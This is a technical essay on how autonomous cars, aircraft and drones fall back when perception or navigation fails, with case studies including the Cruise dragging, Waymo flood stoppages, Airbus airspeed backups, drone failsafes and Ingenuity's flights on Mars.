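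Designers usually make a car fail-operational by duplicating its computers, power supplies, steering and brakes. This protects against a blown fuse but not against fog, which affects the spare cameras too. To keep driving in fog, the car needs a different type of sensor or a manoeuvre that relies less on perception.

### "When in doubt, stop"

A rule that a car should stop when its perception is uncertain works only if the system detects the uncertainty, the car stops somewhere safe, other drivers can see it, and it doesn't block emergency services. The usual argument for the rule is that a stationary car can't run into anybody. The rule is also easy to program and to explain.

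The rule does nothing about silent failures, and it stops the car for every false alarm. If each car had one false alarm every 100 minutes, as in the earlier example, a fleet of 4,000 cars driving ten hours a day would make about 24,000 needless stops a day. A car should therefore come to a full stop only for the more likely and more serious dangers.

Some places are bad places to stop, such as a level crossing, a tunnel or a dip in the road that is filling with water. A map can mark the permanent ones, but not a street that has just flooded.

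The risk from other traffic depends on how long the car is stopped in its lane and how well drivers can see it. Robotaxi stoppages take about 20 minutes to resolve on average, according to Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, cited in GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, 333 arrive in that time. Suppose each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the stopped car in clear weather. The total risk is then about 0.3%, and a car with a poor view of the shoulder might be safer stopping in its lane than pulling over. If fog raises the chance to 1 in 1,000 per vehicle, the total risk reaches 28%. These probabilities are invented, but stopping in the lane is most dangerous in fog, which is also when the car's perception is most likely to be uncertain.

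Stopped robotaxis delayed emergency services during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A substation fire left more than 137,000 customers without electricity and put traffic lights out of action. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but many of them stayed where they were. GSMinfo reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more that day, a total of at least 53 hours. People had to remove about 60 cars from the roads by hand. One robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to the substation spent several minutes freeing another.

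Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. That is plausible for the city as a whole, but it doesn't excuse the blocked ambulance. The outage also exposed a weakness in the rule, which a test with one car would miss. A single cause can leave hundreds of cars uncertain at once, just when the emergency services are busiest and the remote staff who help stuck cars are overloaded.

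### Cruise: a safe stop followed by an unsafe one

On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped after hitting a woman in San Francisco and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

A human driver in a Nissan hit the woman first, as she crossed against the lights, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. Its software would have had to command braking at that instant to avoid hitting her. The robotaxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before the impact and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either.

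The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. It then moved forward again, reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

Two errors led to this second movement. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it still, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software no longer had an accurate track of the woman's position and misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stopped at once. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not register the spot as a stopping place.

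This was a silent failure, even though a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. The manoeuvre ended because a much cruder check detected that the left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others. That triggered an immediate stop 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the vehicle took another three seconds to come to rest.

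Cruise had a reasonable motive for making its cars pull over after some collisions, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is in danger and blocks traffic. But if moving with a person trapped underneath is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for no reason, the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds about 0.01%. The chance is far higher than that when a car has just hit someone and lost track of them. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

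After any contact with a person, a car should stay still until somebody has checked around and under it. This rule is better than "when in doubt, stop", which would have helped here only if the software had registered uncertainty.

Cruise recalled 950 systems and said its updated software would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's first 100 million driverless miles would have included one to ten such collisions.

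California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had relied on a video to inform officials in the first meetings and had not explained the dragging aloud, although the internet connection was poor in several of those meetings. It did not find that they had meant to deceive anyone. Cruise then dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24% (Koopman, 2024). NHTSA closed the federal investigation, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had ceased operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

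### San Antonio: a doubt that led only to slowing

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and carried on. Four days later, the company decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. It said that, because of the defect, a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" for such water.

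The car's sensors detected the water, but none of them could measure its depth. Light from a lidar mounted 2 m above the road meets water 20 m ahead at an angle of only about 6 degrees. Roughly half of the light reflects off the surface, and muddy water scatters or absorbs most of the rest. A camera mainly records the reflection of the sky, and radar waves hardly penetrate water. Cleaning the sensors or waiting for the rain to stop would not have enabled them to measure the depth.

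The right response to water on the road depends on its depth. Driving slowly is sensible in 5 cm of water, but the US National Weather Service warns that about 30 cm of moving water can carry away most cars. Driving slowly into water that deep only delays the danger, so slowing helps only if the car uses the extra time to decide whether to enter and can still stop before the water's edge. With the wet-road figures used earlier, the car needs about 62 m to stop from 40 mph but less than 7 m from 5 m/s (about 11 mph).

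A car could estimate the depth of floodwater from an accurate map of road heights, because still water is level. If the water's edge is where the map puts the road at 20.0 m above sea level, and the lowest point under a bridge is at 19.3 m, the water there is 70 cm deep. On a 2% slope, misplacing the edge by 5 m changes the estimate by 10 cm. The method would fail in fast-flowing water or where the flood had washed the road away, but it could distinguish a puddle from a flooded underpass. The car could also watch whether similar vehicles get through.

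### A narrower operating domain, and more floods in Atlanta

On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This is a reasonable stopgap when a car can't measure a hazard. The operator can try to predict where and when the hazard will occur, though the car's safety then depends on that forecast instead of its sensors.

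On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio incident, a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the weather service had issued a flash flood advisory, Waymo told the local newspaper. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a robotaxi trip by the newspaper's videographer, Rachael Knudsen, that took two and a half hours instead of the usual 20 minutes.

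Knudsen's car got stuck three times, for different reasons. First, its attempt to pull over for safety took it into a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If her account is right, the car had not recognised the hazard, which is a more basic failure than the one in San Antonio. It then took the lane with more water under a bridge, while other cars were getting through in the lane to its left. Waymo agents had to reverse it out of the car park and out from under the bridge.

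Waymo said only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and a handful of others were "temporarily waylaid". TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that by 21 May the company had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston as well as San Antonio. In Texas it acted on the forecast, according to Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026).

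In early December 2026 there was still no sign of a permanent fix for the recall. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report describing one. Some news accounts, including Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), say that a software update addressed the problem, but Waymo's filing describes only an interim remedy, consisting of the operating limits and map changes.

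Waymo did file a software remedy for another 2026 recall, over cars that entered motorway construction zones. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists better recognition of these zones and lower speeds near them. The company began returning to motorways on 25 June, but in November the California DMV barred its cars from the state's motorways, partly because of incidents in construction zones. A final remedy for flooding would therefore also need evidence from real storms to show that it had solved the problem.

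### San Francisco: cars that stopped in the way

The storm that hit San Francisco on 18 November 2026 dropped 58.7 mm of rain on the city centre, the most for that date since 1918. This time the trouble was mostly with cars that did stop. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes when a Waymo car stopped in front of it, in one of the few lanes traffic could still use. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another car blocking traffic on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard.

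San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie counted at least five Waymo robotaxis stranded after a storm flooded the city, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, sat in a flooded junction while other drivers honked. After half an hour of failed attempts, Waymo's staff remotely moved the car to the right-hand lane.

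A car that can't tell 10 cm of water from 50 cm should stop rather than drive in. But human drivers were still using some of these streets, so each unnecessary stop blocked road space that other people needed. Programming the cars to stop less readily would block fewer streets, but more cars might drive into deep water, as in San Antonio. Better information about depth would reduce both errors. So would stopping further back, where a car could still turn round or pull into a side street.

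Waymo had watched the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, but it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m., when streets were already under water. A pause stops new rides straight away, but cars already on the road still have to drop off their passengers and get back to a depot, so the company needs to pause the service before the water rises if those cars are to avoid the floods.

Waymo paused its Bay Area service for the next storm at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, after several days of talks with the city. Officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel because of the storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Waymo said it wanted to help "keep transit corridors clear for first responders", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. It also parked its Los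 Angeles cars during a storm on 1 December, according to Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026).

Withdrawing cars early avoids the problems with stopping better than any manoeuvre on the road, because a car in a depot can't block an ambulance. However, it relies on a forecast, which can be wrong. By the time service paused on 23 November, the predicted rain and wind were already milder than the mayor had first warned, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, although the city still expected tidal flooding. Some passengers also travel anyway, as Knudsen did when she finished her trip in an Uber, whose human driver faced the same flooding. A pause clearly protects the public if people stay at home, but the benefit is less clear if they switch to other cars.

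Local weather is also difficult to forecast. Waymo (2022) points out that many weather stations are at airports, and that one in the San Francisco Bay Area is on a mountain at 3,553 feet, above most of the clouds. Flood forecasts need even more local detail, because one blocked drain can flood a single underpass.

### The weather limits that operators publish

Operators' published limits differ widely. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with a California regulator, includes all rain and fog in the company's operational design domain and excludes driverless operation only when widespread snow or ice has built up on the road. According to the letter, the cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain increases. The 2022 permit that first let Cruise charge for driverless rides in California was much narrower and excluded heavy rain, fog and smoke. In 2025, Tesla warned the first passengers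 of its Austin robotaxis, which carried a safety monitor, that bad weather could limit or halt the service.

Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, at first only in daylight and good weather, and added night driving that summer. Trucks have good reason to start with tighter limits than cars. A loaded truck travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) and braking at 2 m/s² on a wet road needs about 210 m to stop, not counting reaction time. It also needs a longer and wider shoulder to pull over.

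These statements are a poor basis for ranking the companies' technology because they come from different years and don't give figures in millimetres per hour for terms like "heavy rain". A broad permit also doesn't mean that a company runs its cars in all the conditions the permit allows. Waymo reserves the right to restrict service at any time, and it paused in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports. It launched in Denver in September 2026 while still testing its cars in snow. Waymo doesn't publish its daily operating limits in advance, though these matter most to passengers.

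Weather-based limits also don't cover some floods. High tides can flood San Francisco's low-lying streets with little or no rain, and a burst water main can flood a street on a sunny day. AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a burst main, but the company did not answer.

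## What an aircraft can do when it cannot stop

A robotaxi can stop in a flooded street, although it blocks traffic. An aircraft has to keep producing lift, so its fallback has to be another way of flying. Staying in the air takes much less information than reaching a destination or landing.

| Task | What the aircraft has to know |
|---|---|
| Stay in the air | Its attitude (which way it is tilted), its engine power and, for an aeroplane, a rough airspeed |
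| Hold a height | The outside air pressure |
| Reach a place | Its position, or its heading, speed, the wind and the time flown |
| Avoid other traffic | Where other aircraft are and how they are moving |
| Land | Its height above the ground, its speed over the ground and a clear place to come down |

An aircraft that has lost its position can still do everything in the first two rows. Fog and radio interference do not affect the gyroscopes and accelerometers that supply its attitude. But every flight has to end with a landing, the last row, so continuing to fly mostly gives the aircraft time to recover the missing information or find a landing that needs less of it.

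### Flying with a doubtful airspeed

In steady level flight, a wing's lift equals the aircraft's weight. Lift grows with the angle of attack and with the square of the speed, so each speed needs its own angle. Suppose an airliner flies level at 250 knots with its wing 4° above the angle that gives no lift. At 200 knots, it needs (250/200)² times that angle, or 6.25°. Each speed also needs its own thrust, because thrust has to balance drag. A crew that sets the right pitch and thrust will therefore fly at roughly the right speed, even without a working airspeed reading.

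SmartCockpit's training slides, *A340 Unreliable Speed Indication*, list the pitch and thrust settings that A330 and A340 pilots memorise. Just after take-off, pilots raise the nose to 15° at full thrust. Later in the climb, they use climb thrust and hold the nose at 10° until about 10,000 feet (3,000 m), then at 5°. These settings are only a safe start. Once the aircraft is high enough, the crew levels off and looks up more exact settings for the aircraft's weight, height and flap position.

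Airbus' *Safety First* (2007) warns crews not to reject a suspect air-data source instinctively, because two or even all three sources can give identical wrong readings in ice or volcanic ash. If the crew cannot tell which source is right, it can fly by the pitch and thrust tables until landing.

Newer Airbus aircraft calculate a backup speed from the angle of attack, the weight and the load factor (how hard the wing is pulling, relative to the weight). The lift relation gives

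speed = k × √(load factor × weight / angle of attack),

where k depends on the air density and the flap setting. According to Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, the result is accurate to within 15 knots. That is good enough to stay in the air but leaves little room near the runway. If an aircraft approaches at 135 knots and stalls at 110, a 15-knot error uses up more than half the margin.

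The backup speed depends on angle-of-attack vanes instead of pitot tubes. If the vanes stick at 4° while the real angle is 12°, the calculated speed is √3 (about 1.7) times the true speed. Ice can block both kinds of sensor, so another source of airspeed is useful. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) states that the company's system can also derive airspeed from the engines, which are less sensitive to debris than a pitot tube.

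The calculated speed also keeps the autopilot running. Older Airbus software needed two airspeed sources that agreed, and it handed the aircraft to the pilots if it lost them. The Airbus article describes what the updated software does instead:

| Air data left | What the autopilot still does |
|---|---|
| One normal source | Flies the aircraft and can follow an approach, but cannot land it |
| Only the backup speed | The same, but only towards targets that the crew selects by hand |
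| None | Holds level flight and heading with the flaps retracted, with thrust set for the middle of the safe speed range |

Each row of that table requires less knowledge than the one before and provides less in return, which is sensible for any fallback. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports that the backup speed activates more than once a day across the fleet, although only 31% of A320-family aircraft and 11% of A330s had the upgrade by then. Most icing of pitot tubes in flight is temporary, so crews can switch back to the normal speed reading once it recovers.

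### Coasting without a position

An aircraft that loses satellite positioning can calculate its movement from its inertial sensors. After time t, a constant accelerometer error b produces a speed error of bt and a position error of ½bt². In the first section's example, where the accelerometer error is 0.01 m/s², the position error therefore grows from 18 m after one minute to 1,800 m after ten.

Gyroscope errors can be worse. The software has to subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings, and if its estimate of the aircraft's tilt is off by 0.06°, about a thousandth of gravity appears as a sideways acceleration of 0.01 m/s². If the gyroscope drifts at a steady rate w, the tilt error keeps growing, and after time t the position error is gwt³/6, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A drift of 10° per hour, plausible for a cheap sensor, produces an error of 17 m after one minute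 and about 17 km after ten. At 0.01° per hour, as in an airliner's far more expensive unit, the error is 17 m after ten minutes.

Over several hours, horizontal errors swing back and forth in an 84.4-minute cycle instead of continuing to grow, according to *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, teaching material from the US Air Force Academy. As the calculated position moves around the curved Earth, the software's estimate of "down" turns with it, which produces a false acceleration in the opposite direction. The accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² would therefore cause a position error of at most about 13 km, after 42 minutes, and then the error would shrink. This limit helps an airliner on a long flight, but a drone with 20 minutes of battery would run out of power while the error was still growing.

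Dead reckoning is useful for much less time on small drones. In the ArduPilot forum thread *Dead Reckoning Stops Early Due to EKF Failsafe*, a developer's reply gives a rule of thumb of about 30 seconds without satellite positioning, a downward camera or a similar source, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

Knowing the wind helps a multirotor estimate its position. The tilt it needs to push through the air indicates its airspeed, and adding the wind gives its speed over the ground. The position error then grows in proportion to time. A wind estimate that is off by 1 m/s produces a position error of 30 m after 30 seconds and 600 m after ten minutes. In ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe*, a drone that loses GPS flies towards home using such an estimate. When a preset time runs out, it lands wherever it is, because by then the calculated position is too unreliable to follow.

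### How a drone's autopilot recognises a bad position

ArduPilot and PX4 are open-source autopilot programs for drones, and their manuals describe in detail how each one decides that its position is wrong.

ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes a check on the Kalman filter that combines the sensor readings. The filter scores how badly the compass, position and velocity data fit its predictions, from 0 for a good fit to 1 for a very poor one. If two of the three scores stay above a limit for one second, the failsafe triggers. In the manual's example, interference, probably from a radio tower, pushed the position and velocity scores above a limit of 0.8, and the drone began to land. A higher limit lets a drone with a bad compass fly further away before it lands. A limit as low as 0.6 can make a healthy drone land during a sharp turn.

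The filter also rejects GPS readings that jump too far from its prediction. It cannot reject them indefinitely, because its own inertial estimate drifts. After about seven seconds of disagreement, it usually resets its position to the GPS reading. This is the right response if the inertial sensors had drifted. But if the GPS signal is false, the drone adopts the false position, and the alarm stops because the filter's estimate now matches the GPS.

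PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists two conditions, either of which makes a position invalid. One is that too much time has passed since a sensor last measured speed or horizontal position. This works well for jamming, because jamming stops the data. The other, for hovering aircraft, is that the estimated position error exceeds a limit. That estimate comes from the position filter itself, so a filter that underestimates its error can be 100 m off and still pass.

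PX4 can also compare the positions from two satellite receivers and warn if they differ by more than 5 m horizontally or 10 m vertically for two seconds. That would catch a faulty receiver, but a spoofer's signal reaches both antennas and gives both receivers nearly the same false position.

Operators can also choose how much weight the filter gives satellite data. In the default setting that PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight* describes, the filter resets if the signal disappears and no other position source is left, which can end the mission. The alternative gives priority to other sources when satellite data are unreliable. The default suits a short gap over open country, and the alternative suits a drone that is likely to receive false signals and has a better source of position data, such as a camera.

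### Hover, return, land, descend or open a parachute

Once the autopilot has detected the problem, what it can do depends on what it still knows.

| Action | What the drone has to know | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Its height and its movement over the ground | The battery runs down, or a false position drags it away |
| Return home | Its position, the home position, a clear route and the remaining battery | It flies to the wrong place |
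| Land at once | Its height, its movement over the ground and what is below | It comes down on a person, a road or water |
| Descend without a position | Its attitude and a rough rate of descent | It drifts with the wind |
| Open a parachute | That it is out of control and high enough | Nobody can steer it or undo the decision |

By default, PX4 responds to most problems by hovering for a set time, or circling if the drone has fixed wings, so that the operator can step in. If it lacks the position information it needs for automatic flight, it returns home if it has a valid position on the map, lands if it only knows its movement relative to a nearby starting point, and otherwise descends without controlling its position. ArduPilot lands by default, while letting a pilot steer. For hybrid aircraft that take off vertically, its response depends on whether anyone is at the controls. It lands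 an aircraft on an automatic mission, and in other modes it holds the height and lets the pilot fly home by hand.

The blind descent is crude but requires very little. PX4's *Descend Mode (Fixed-Wing)* describes an aeroplane circling at a fixed bank angle, first at a constant height in case the position recovers, then sinking at 0.5 m/s. A descent from 100 m takes 200 seconds, during which an 8 m/s wind carries the circle 1.6 km. This may be acceptable over farmland, but near a town or an airport it could be worse than deliberately ending the flight. PX4's development version lets operators of drones with parachutes choose to end the flight instead.

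Returning home is the worst option if the drone has a false position that seems valid, even though it looks cautious. Suppose a spoofer makes the drone's position appear 500 m east of the truth. The drone flies until its reported position matches home, but it is then actually 500 m west of home, possibly over a road. If the false position stays fixed as the drone moves, the drone never appears to get closer to home, so it keeps flying until its battery is empty. Hovering with a false position isn't safe either, but the blind descent limits how far the drone can stray.

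Wind can also make a return impossible. A drone that flies at 15 m/s through the air covers 3 km in two minutes with a 10 m/s tailwind, but needs ten minutes to come back. PX4 can compare the time needed for the return with the remaining flight time and turn back early. It cannot do this without a valid position or if the battery's capacity is missing from the settings, and in that case it gives no warning.

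Landing at once can fail too, as an Amazon test at Pendleton on 21 February 2025 showed. Staff had deliberately put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 delivery drone to test its response. According to the NTSB, the MK30 detected the other drone and descended, hit the cart and came to rest beside it. It then climbed without a command, began to swing and crashed. The NTSB gave no reason for the climb but identified the MK30's failure to stay clear of the cart as the cause of the accident.

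### Other aircraft in haze and cloud

At a closing speed of 120 m/s, a drone or light aircraft that relies on cameras to avoid a collision needs to detect a light aircraft about 1.5 km away, as calculated earlier. If its camera has a 60° field of view across 4,000 pixels, a fuselage 1.3 m wide, seen head-on, covers only about three pixels at that distance, and the wings are less than one pixel thick.

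Haze removes contrast in the same way as fog. At a distance of 1.5 km, 41% of the contrast is left when visibility is 5 km, and about 11% when visibility is 2 km. Inside a cloud, where visibility is often below 100 m, none is left at that distance.

An aircraft on a collision course is especially hard to detect. If two aircraft flying straight at constant speeds are going to collide, each stays at a constant angle as seen from the other. The other aircraft therefore does not move across the camera image, so software that looks for moving specks is worst at finding it. It can even look like a speck of dirt on the lens. It grows as it approaches, but from 1.5 km its apparent size takes more than six seconds to double.

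An aircraft's system, like a car's, should treat everything beyond its real detection distance as hidden. When haze cuts that distance below 1.5 km, the camera alone no longer gives enough warning.

Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, which works in cloud. A drone running PX4 can respond to these broadcasts by returning, landing or holding its position. But the broadcasts miss any aircraft without a transmitter, and they give the wrong position for one whose satellite navigation is being spoofed. Amazon says that its operations team monitors them, and that the drone's own ability to spot and avoid an aircraft may be its last line of defence. Radar also works in cloud and would cover both gaps. However, doubling its range with the same antenna takes 16 times the power, which is hard for a small drone to supply.

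### Landing by camera

A camera can guide an aircraft to a runway without satellites or radio beams. In a common design, a neural network finds the runway's four corners in the image. Each corner has two coordinates, so the software has eight numbers from which to solve for the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation. The two extra numbers provide a check. If the four corners could not belong to a real runway seen from any possible position, at least one of them is wrong.

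Newer systems of this kind also estimate an error for each corner, from which the error in height can be calculated using geometry. Suppose the software measures the angle down to the touchdown point with a standard error of 0.05°. On a normal 3° approach, an aircraft 60 m up is 1,145 m from that point, so the height error is 1,145 × tan 0.05°, or 1 m. Multiplying by 5.33, as satellite receivers do, gives a protection level of 5.3 m. If the alert limit is 10 m, the protection level is within it and the aircraft may continue. If mist triples the angle error, the protection level rises to 16 m and the aircraft should abandon the approach.

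An aircraft needs less information to climb away than to land. It must know its attitude, thrust and airspeed, and a climb path clear of hills, but it no longer needs the exact position of the runway. Climbing away is therefore a good fallback while the aircraft has enough fuel and somewhere better to land. A system should abandon the approach early if it loses track of the runway for more than a moment or if the camera data conflicts with another source, because a descending airliner keeps sinking briefly before it starts to climb.

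The calculation fails if the network finds the wrong object. Suppose it picks out a taxiway 23 m wide, but the software assumes a runway width of 45 m. The corners are sharp, fit a rectangle and have small stated errors, but the software places the aircraft about twice as far away and twice as high as it is. At a true height of 60 m, it calculates 117 m. More pixels would only shrink the stated errors, without correcting the position. A radio altimeter or a comparison with a satellite fix would expose the mistake immediately. A monitor for unfamiliar images might not, because a taxiway looks much like a runway.

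### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can rarely prove that a complex controller, such as a neural network, will always behave safely. Runtime assurance avoids the need for such a proof. The complex controller flies the aircraft while a monitor keeps checking whether a simple, well-tested controller could still bring the aircraft to safety. The simple controller takes over just before this becomes impossible.

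Suppose a complex controller is flying a drone downwards at 5 m/s. The simple controller reacts in 0.2 seconds and can then slow the descent at 4 m/s². The drone descends 1 m during the reaction and another 5²/(2 × 4), or 3.1 m, while braking. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller before the drone gets lower than 4.1 m, whatever the reason for the dive.

US Air Force F-16 fighters use the same principle, with the pilot as the complex controller. A computer compares the path the aircraft would take in a last-moment recovery with a stored terrain map. If the pilot does not act in time, perhaps after losing consciousness, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

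These safeguards depend on accurate data. If the drone's altimeter reads 10 m too high, the monitor still calculates 5.9 m of spare height when the drone reaches the ground, so the simple controller never takes over. Even if it did, it would use the same wrong height. A proof that the simple controller is correct doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the state estimate is true. Similarly, a fighter with a wrong position estimate compares its path with the wrong terrain.

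Designers can add a margin for the error in the estimate, which works if they know how large the error can be. A simple controller that uses different data, or less of it, is a better remedy. When pitot tubes are blocked, for example, an autopilot that holds pitch and thrust needs no airspeed data, unlike one that holds the last known airspeed.

### Two flights on Mars

NASA's helicopter Ingenuity, which flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024, tested the strengths and weaknesses of a simpler backup. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so the helicopter had to fly itself. It used an inertial unit, a laser altimeter and a downward camera that took 30 pictures a second. The software used each picture's timestamp to predict where rocks and other features should appear, then used the difference between their predicted and observed positions to correct its estimates of the helicopter's position,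 speed and attitude.

On flight 6, on 22 May 2021, the helicopter's camera system lost one picture about 54 seconds after take-off. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains that every later picture arrived with the wrong timestamp. If each timestamp was off by one frame, a thirtieth of a second, then at 4 m/s the ground would appear 13 cm from where the software expected it, and the software would correct an error that did not exist. Tilting made this worse, since turning at 20° per second from 10 m up would shift the view by another 12 cm. Each false correction moved the helicopter, which led to more false corrections, and it swung by more than 20°.

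Ingenuity still landed safely, about 5 m from its target. The engineers had designed the controls to tolerate large timing errors, which kept it in the air. According to NASA's *What We're Learning About Ingenuity's Flight Control and Aerodynamic Performance*, the helicopter descended at 1 m/s and, for the last metre, ignored the camera and used only its inertial unit, in case dust hid the ground. Over that second, an accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² would add half a centimetre of error to the position estimate. Once the software stopped using the mistimed pictures, the helicopter stopped swinging and levelled itself.

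The engineers designed the fallback for dust, but it also saved the aircraft from a timing error they had not foreseen. This is a strong argument for fallbacks that need less information, because they protect against failures nobody predicted.

By flight 72, on 18 January 2024, Ingenuity had reached a region of steep, smooth sand ripples that gave the camera little to track. SpaceNews reports that navigation was already struggling on flight 70, and that flight 71 ended in an emergency landing with a sideways speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times the design limit. Flight 72 was meant to be a short hop to find out where the helicopter was.

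The helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the software could no longer find enough surface features from about 20 seconds after take-off. In the most likely of several possible accounts, the helicopter hit the slope of a ripple while moving quickly sideways, and the sudden tilt broke all four blades. Grip said that fatigue or unseen damage from flight 71 may have contributed.

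The same landing software could not help on flight 72, because switching to the inertial unit for the last metre could not remove an error that had built up over the first eleven metres. An inertial unit measures changes in speed, so it needs a starting speed from another sensor, and the camera had stopped supplying a good one for most of the descent. If the software misjudges the tilt by 1°, Martian gravity adds a false sideways acceleration of 0.065 m/s², which produces a speed error of about 0.8 m/s after 12 seconds, above the limit of 0.5 m/s.

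Ingenuity had no good option once it was in the air over that sand. It could not hover until the ground became less smooth, and it had no second way to measure its sideways speed. The important decision was whether to take off at all, but Ingenuity was standing in the middle of the ripples, so staying on the ground would also have ended its flying.

### Acts that nobody can undo

A false alarm that makes an aircraft hover for ten seconds wastes only ten seconds of battery, but cutting the motors after wrongly detecting a touchdown destroys the aircraft and may kill someone. The cost rule from the section on detection shows how much more evidence is needed before cutting the motors.

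Suppose cutting the motors in mid-air is 10,000 times as bad as letting them run for a moment too long on the ground. The software should then cut them only if the probability that the aircraft has landed is above 99.99%. Now suppose a height sensor falsely signals a touchdown on one flight in 1,000. Each flight also has one real landing, so 1,000 out of 1,001 signals are true, or about 99.9%. This is below the threshold, so the software shouldn't cut the motors based on that signal alone.

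If a second sensor had the same error rate and failed independently, both would give a false signal on fewer than one flight in a million, which easily meets the requirement. But if 20% of the false signals come from a cause that fools both sensors, both will be wrong on one flight in 5,000, which gives only 99.98% certainty. To meet the requirement at these error rates, shared causes must account for less than about 10% of false signals. An irreversible act therefore needs confirmation from a source that fails for different reasons. Amazon's two drones at Pendleton cut their motors on the basis of one wrong altitude reading.

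Waiting is a weaker form of confirmation because it filters out a brief spike but not a stuck reading. ArduPilot's *Crash Check* cuts the motors only if several conditions all hold for two seconds. Two of these conditions are that the drone leans away from the angle the autopilot commands and that its acceleration stays below 3 m/s². A falling or tumbling drone might well fail the second condition, so the two together suggest that the drone is lying on its side.

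Ingenuity's designers also limited the harm that a false touchdown detection could do. The software checked for touchdown only when it calculated that the legs were within half a metre of the ground, and it detected touchdown when the descent speed dropped by 25 cm/s. It then flattened the blades to remove their lift but kept them turning for three more seconds. If it had falsely detected touchdown at half a metre, the helicopter would have hit the ground at about 2.2 m/s instead of 1 m/s. The height and speed checks were not fully independent, because both relied on the inertial unit in the last metre. But the altimeter had set the starting height just before, and a second of drift could add very little error.

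Deciding when to open a parachute is hard because neither opening it nor waiting can be undone. A drone that starts to fall from 60 m reaches 30 m in 2.5 seconds, and below some height a parachute no longer has time to open. ArduPilot therefore requires the release conditions to hold for only one second before it stops the motors and opens the parachute, during which the drone falls 5 m. The conditions include a lean angle at least 30° from the commanded one and a barometer that shows no climb. The barometer works on a different principle from the gyroscopes, so it provides an independent check, although the manual warns that a noisy barometer can prevent the release.

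The flight controller can also fail. PX4's *Parachute* states that the parachute will not open if the flight software has crashed, unless a separate device triggers it. PX4 supports such a device, which uses its own sensors to decide when to open the parachute. The device covers the one failure that the autopilot can never report, but it can also bring down a healthy drone if it triggers by mistake.

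## When control passes to a human

Before a car stops or an aircraft gives up its route, many designs try one more fallback, which is to hand control to a driver, a pilot or a remote operator. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The person can perceive what the machine cannot.
2. The person is ready to act.
3. Enough time is left for a safe takeover.
4. The person understands what has gone wrong.

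A handover requires all four conditions. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold at once only about 66% of the time.

### Fog and glare affect people too

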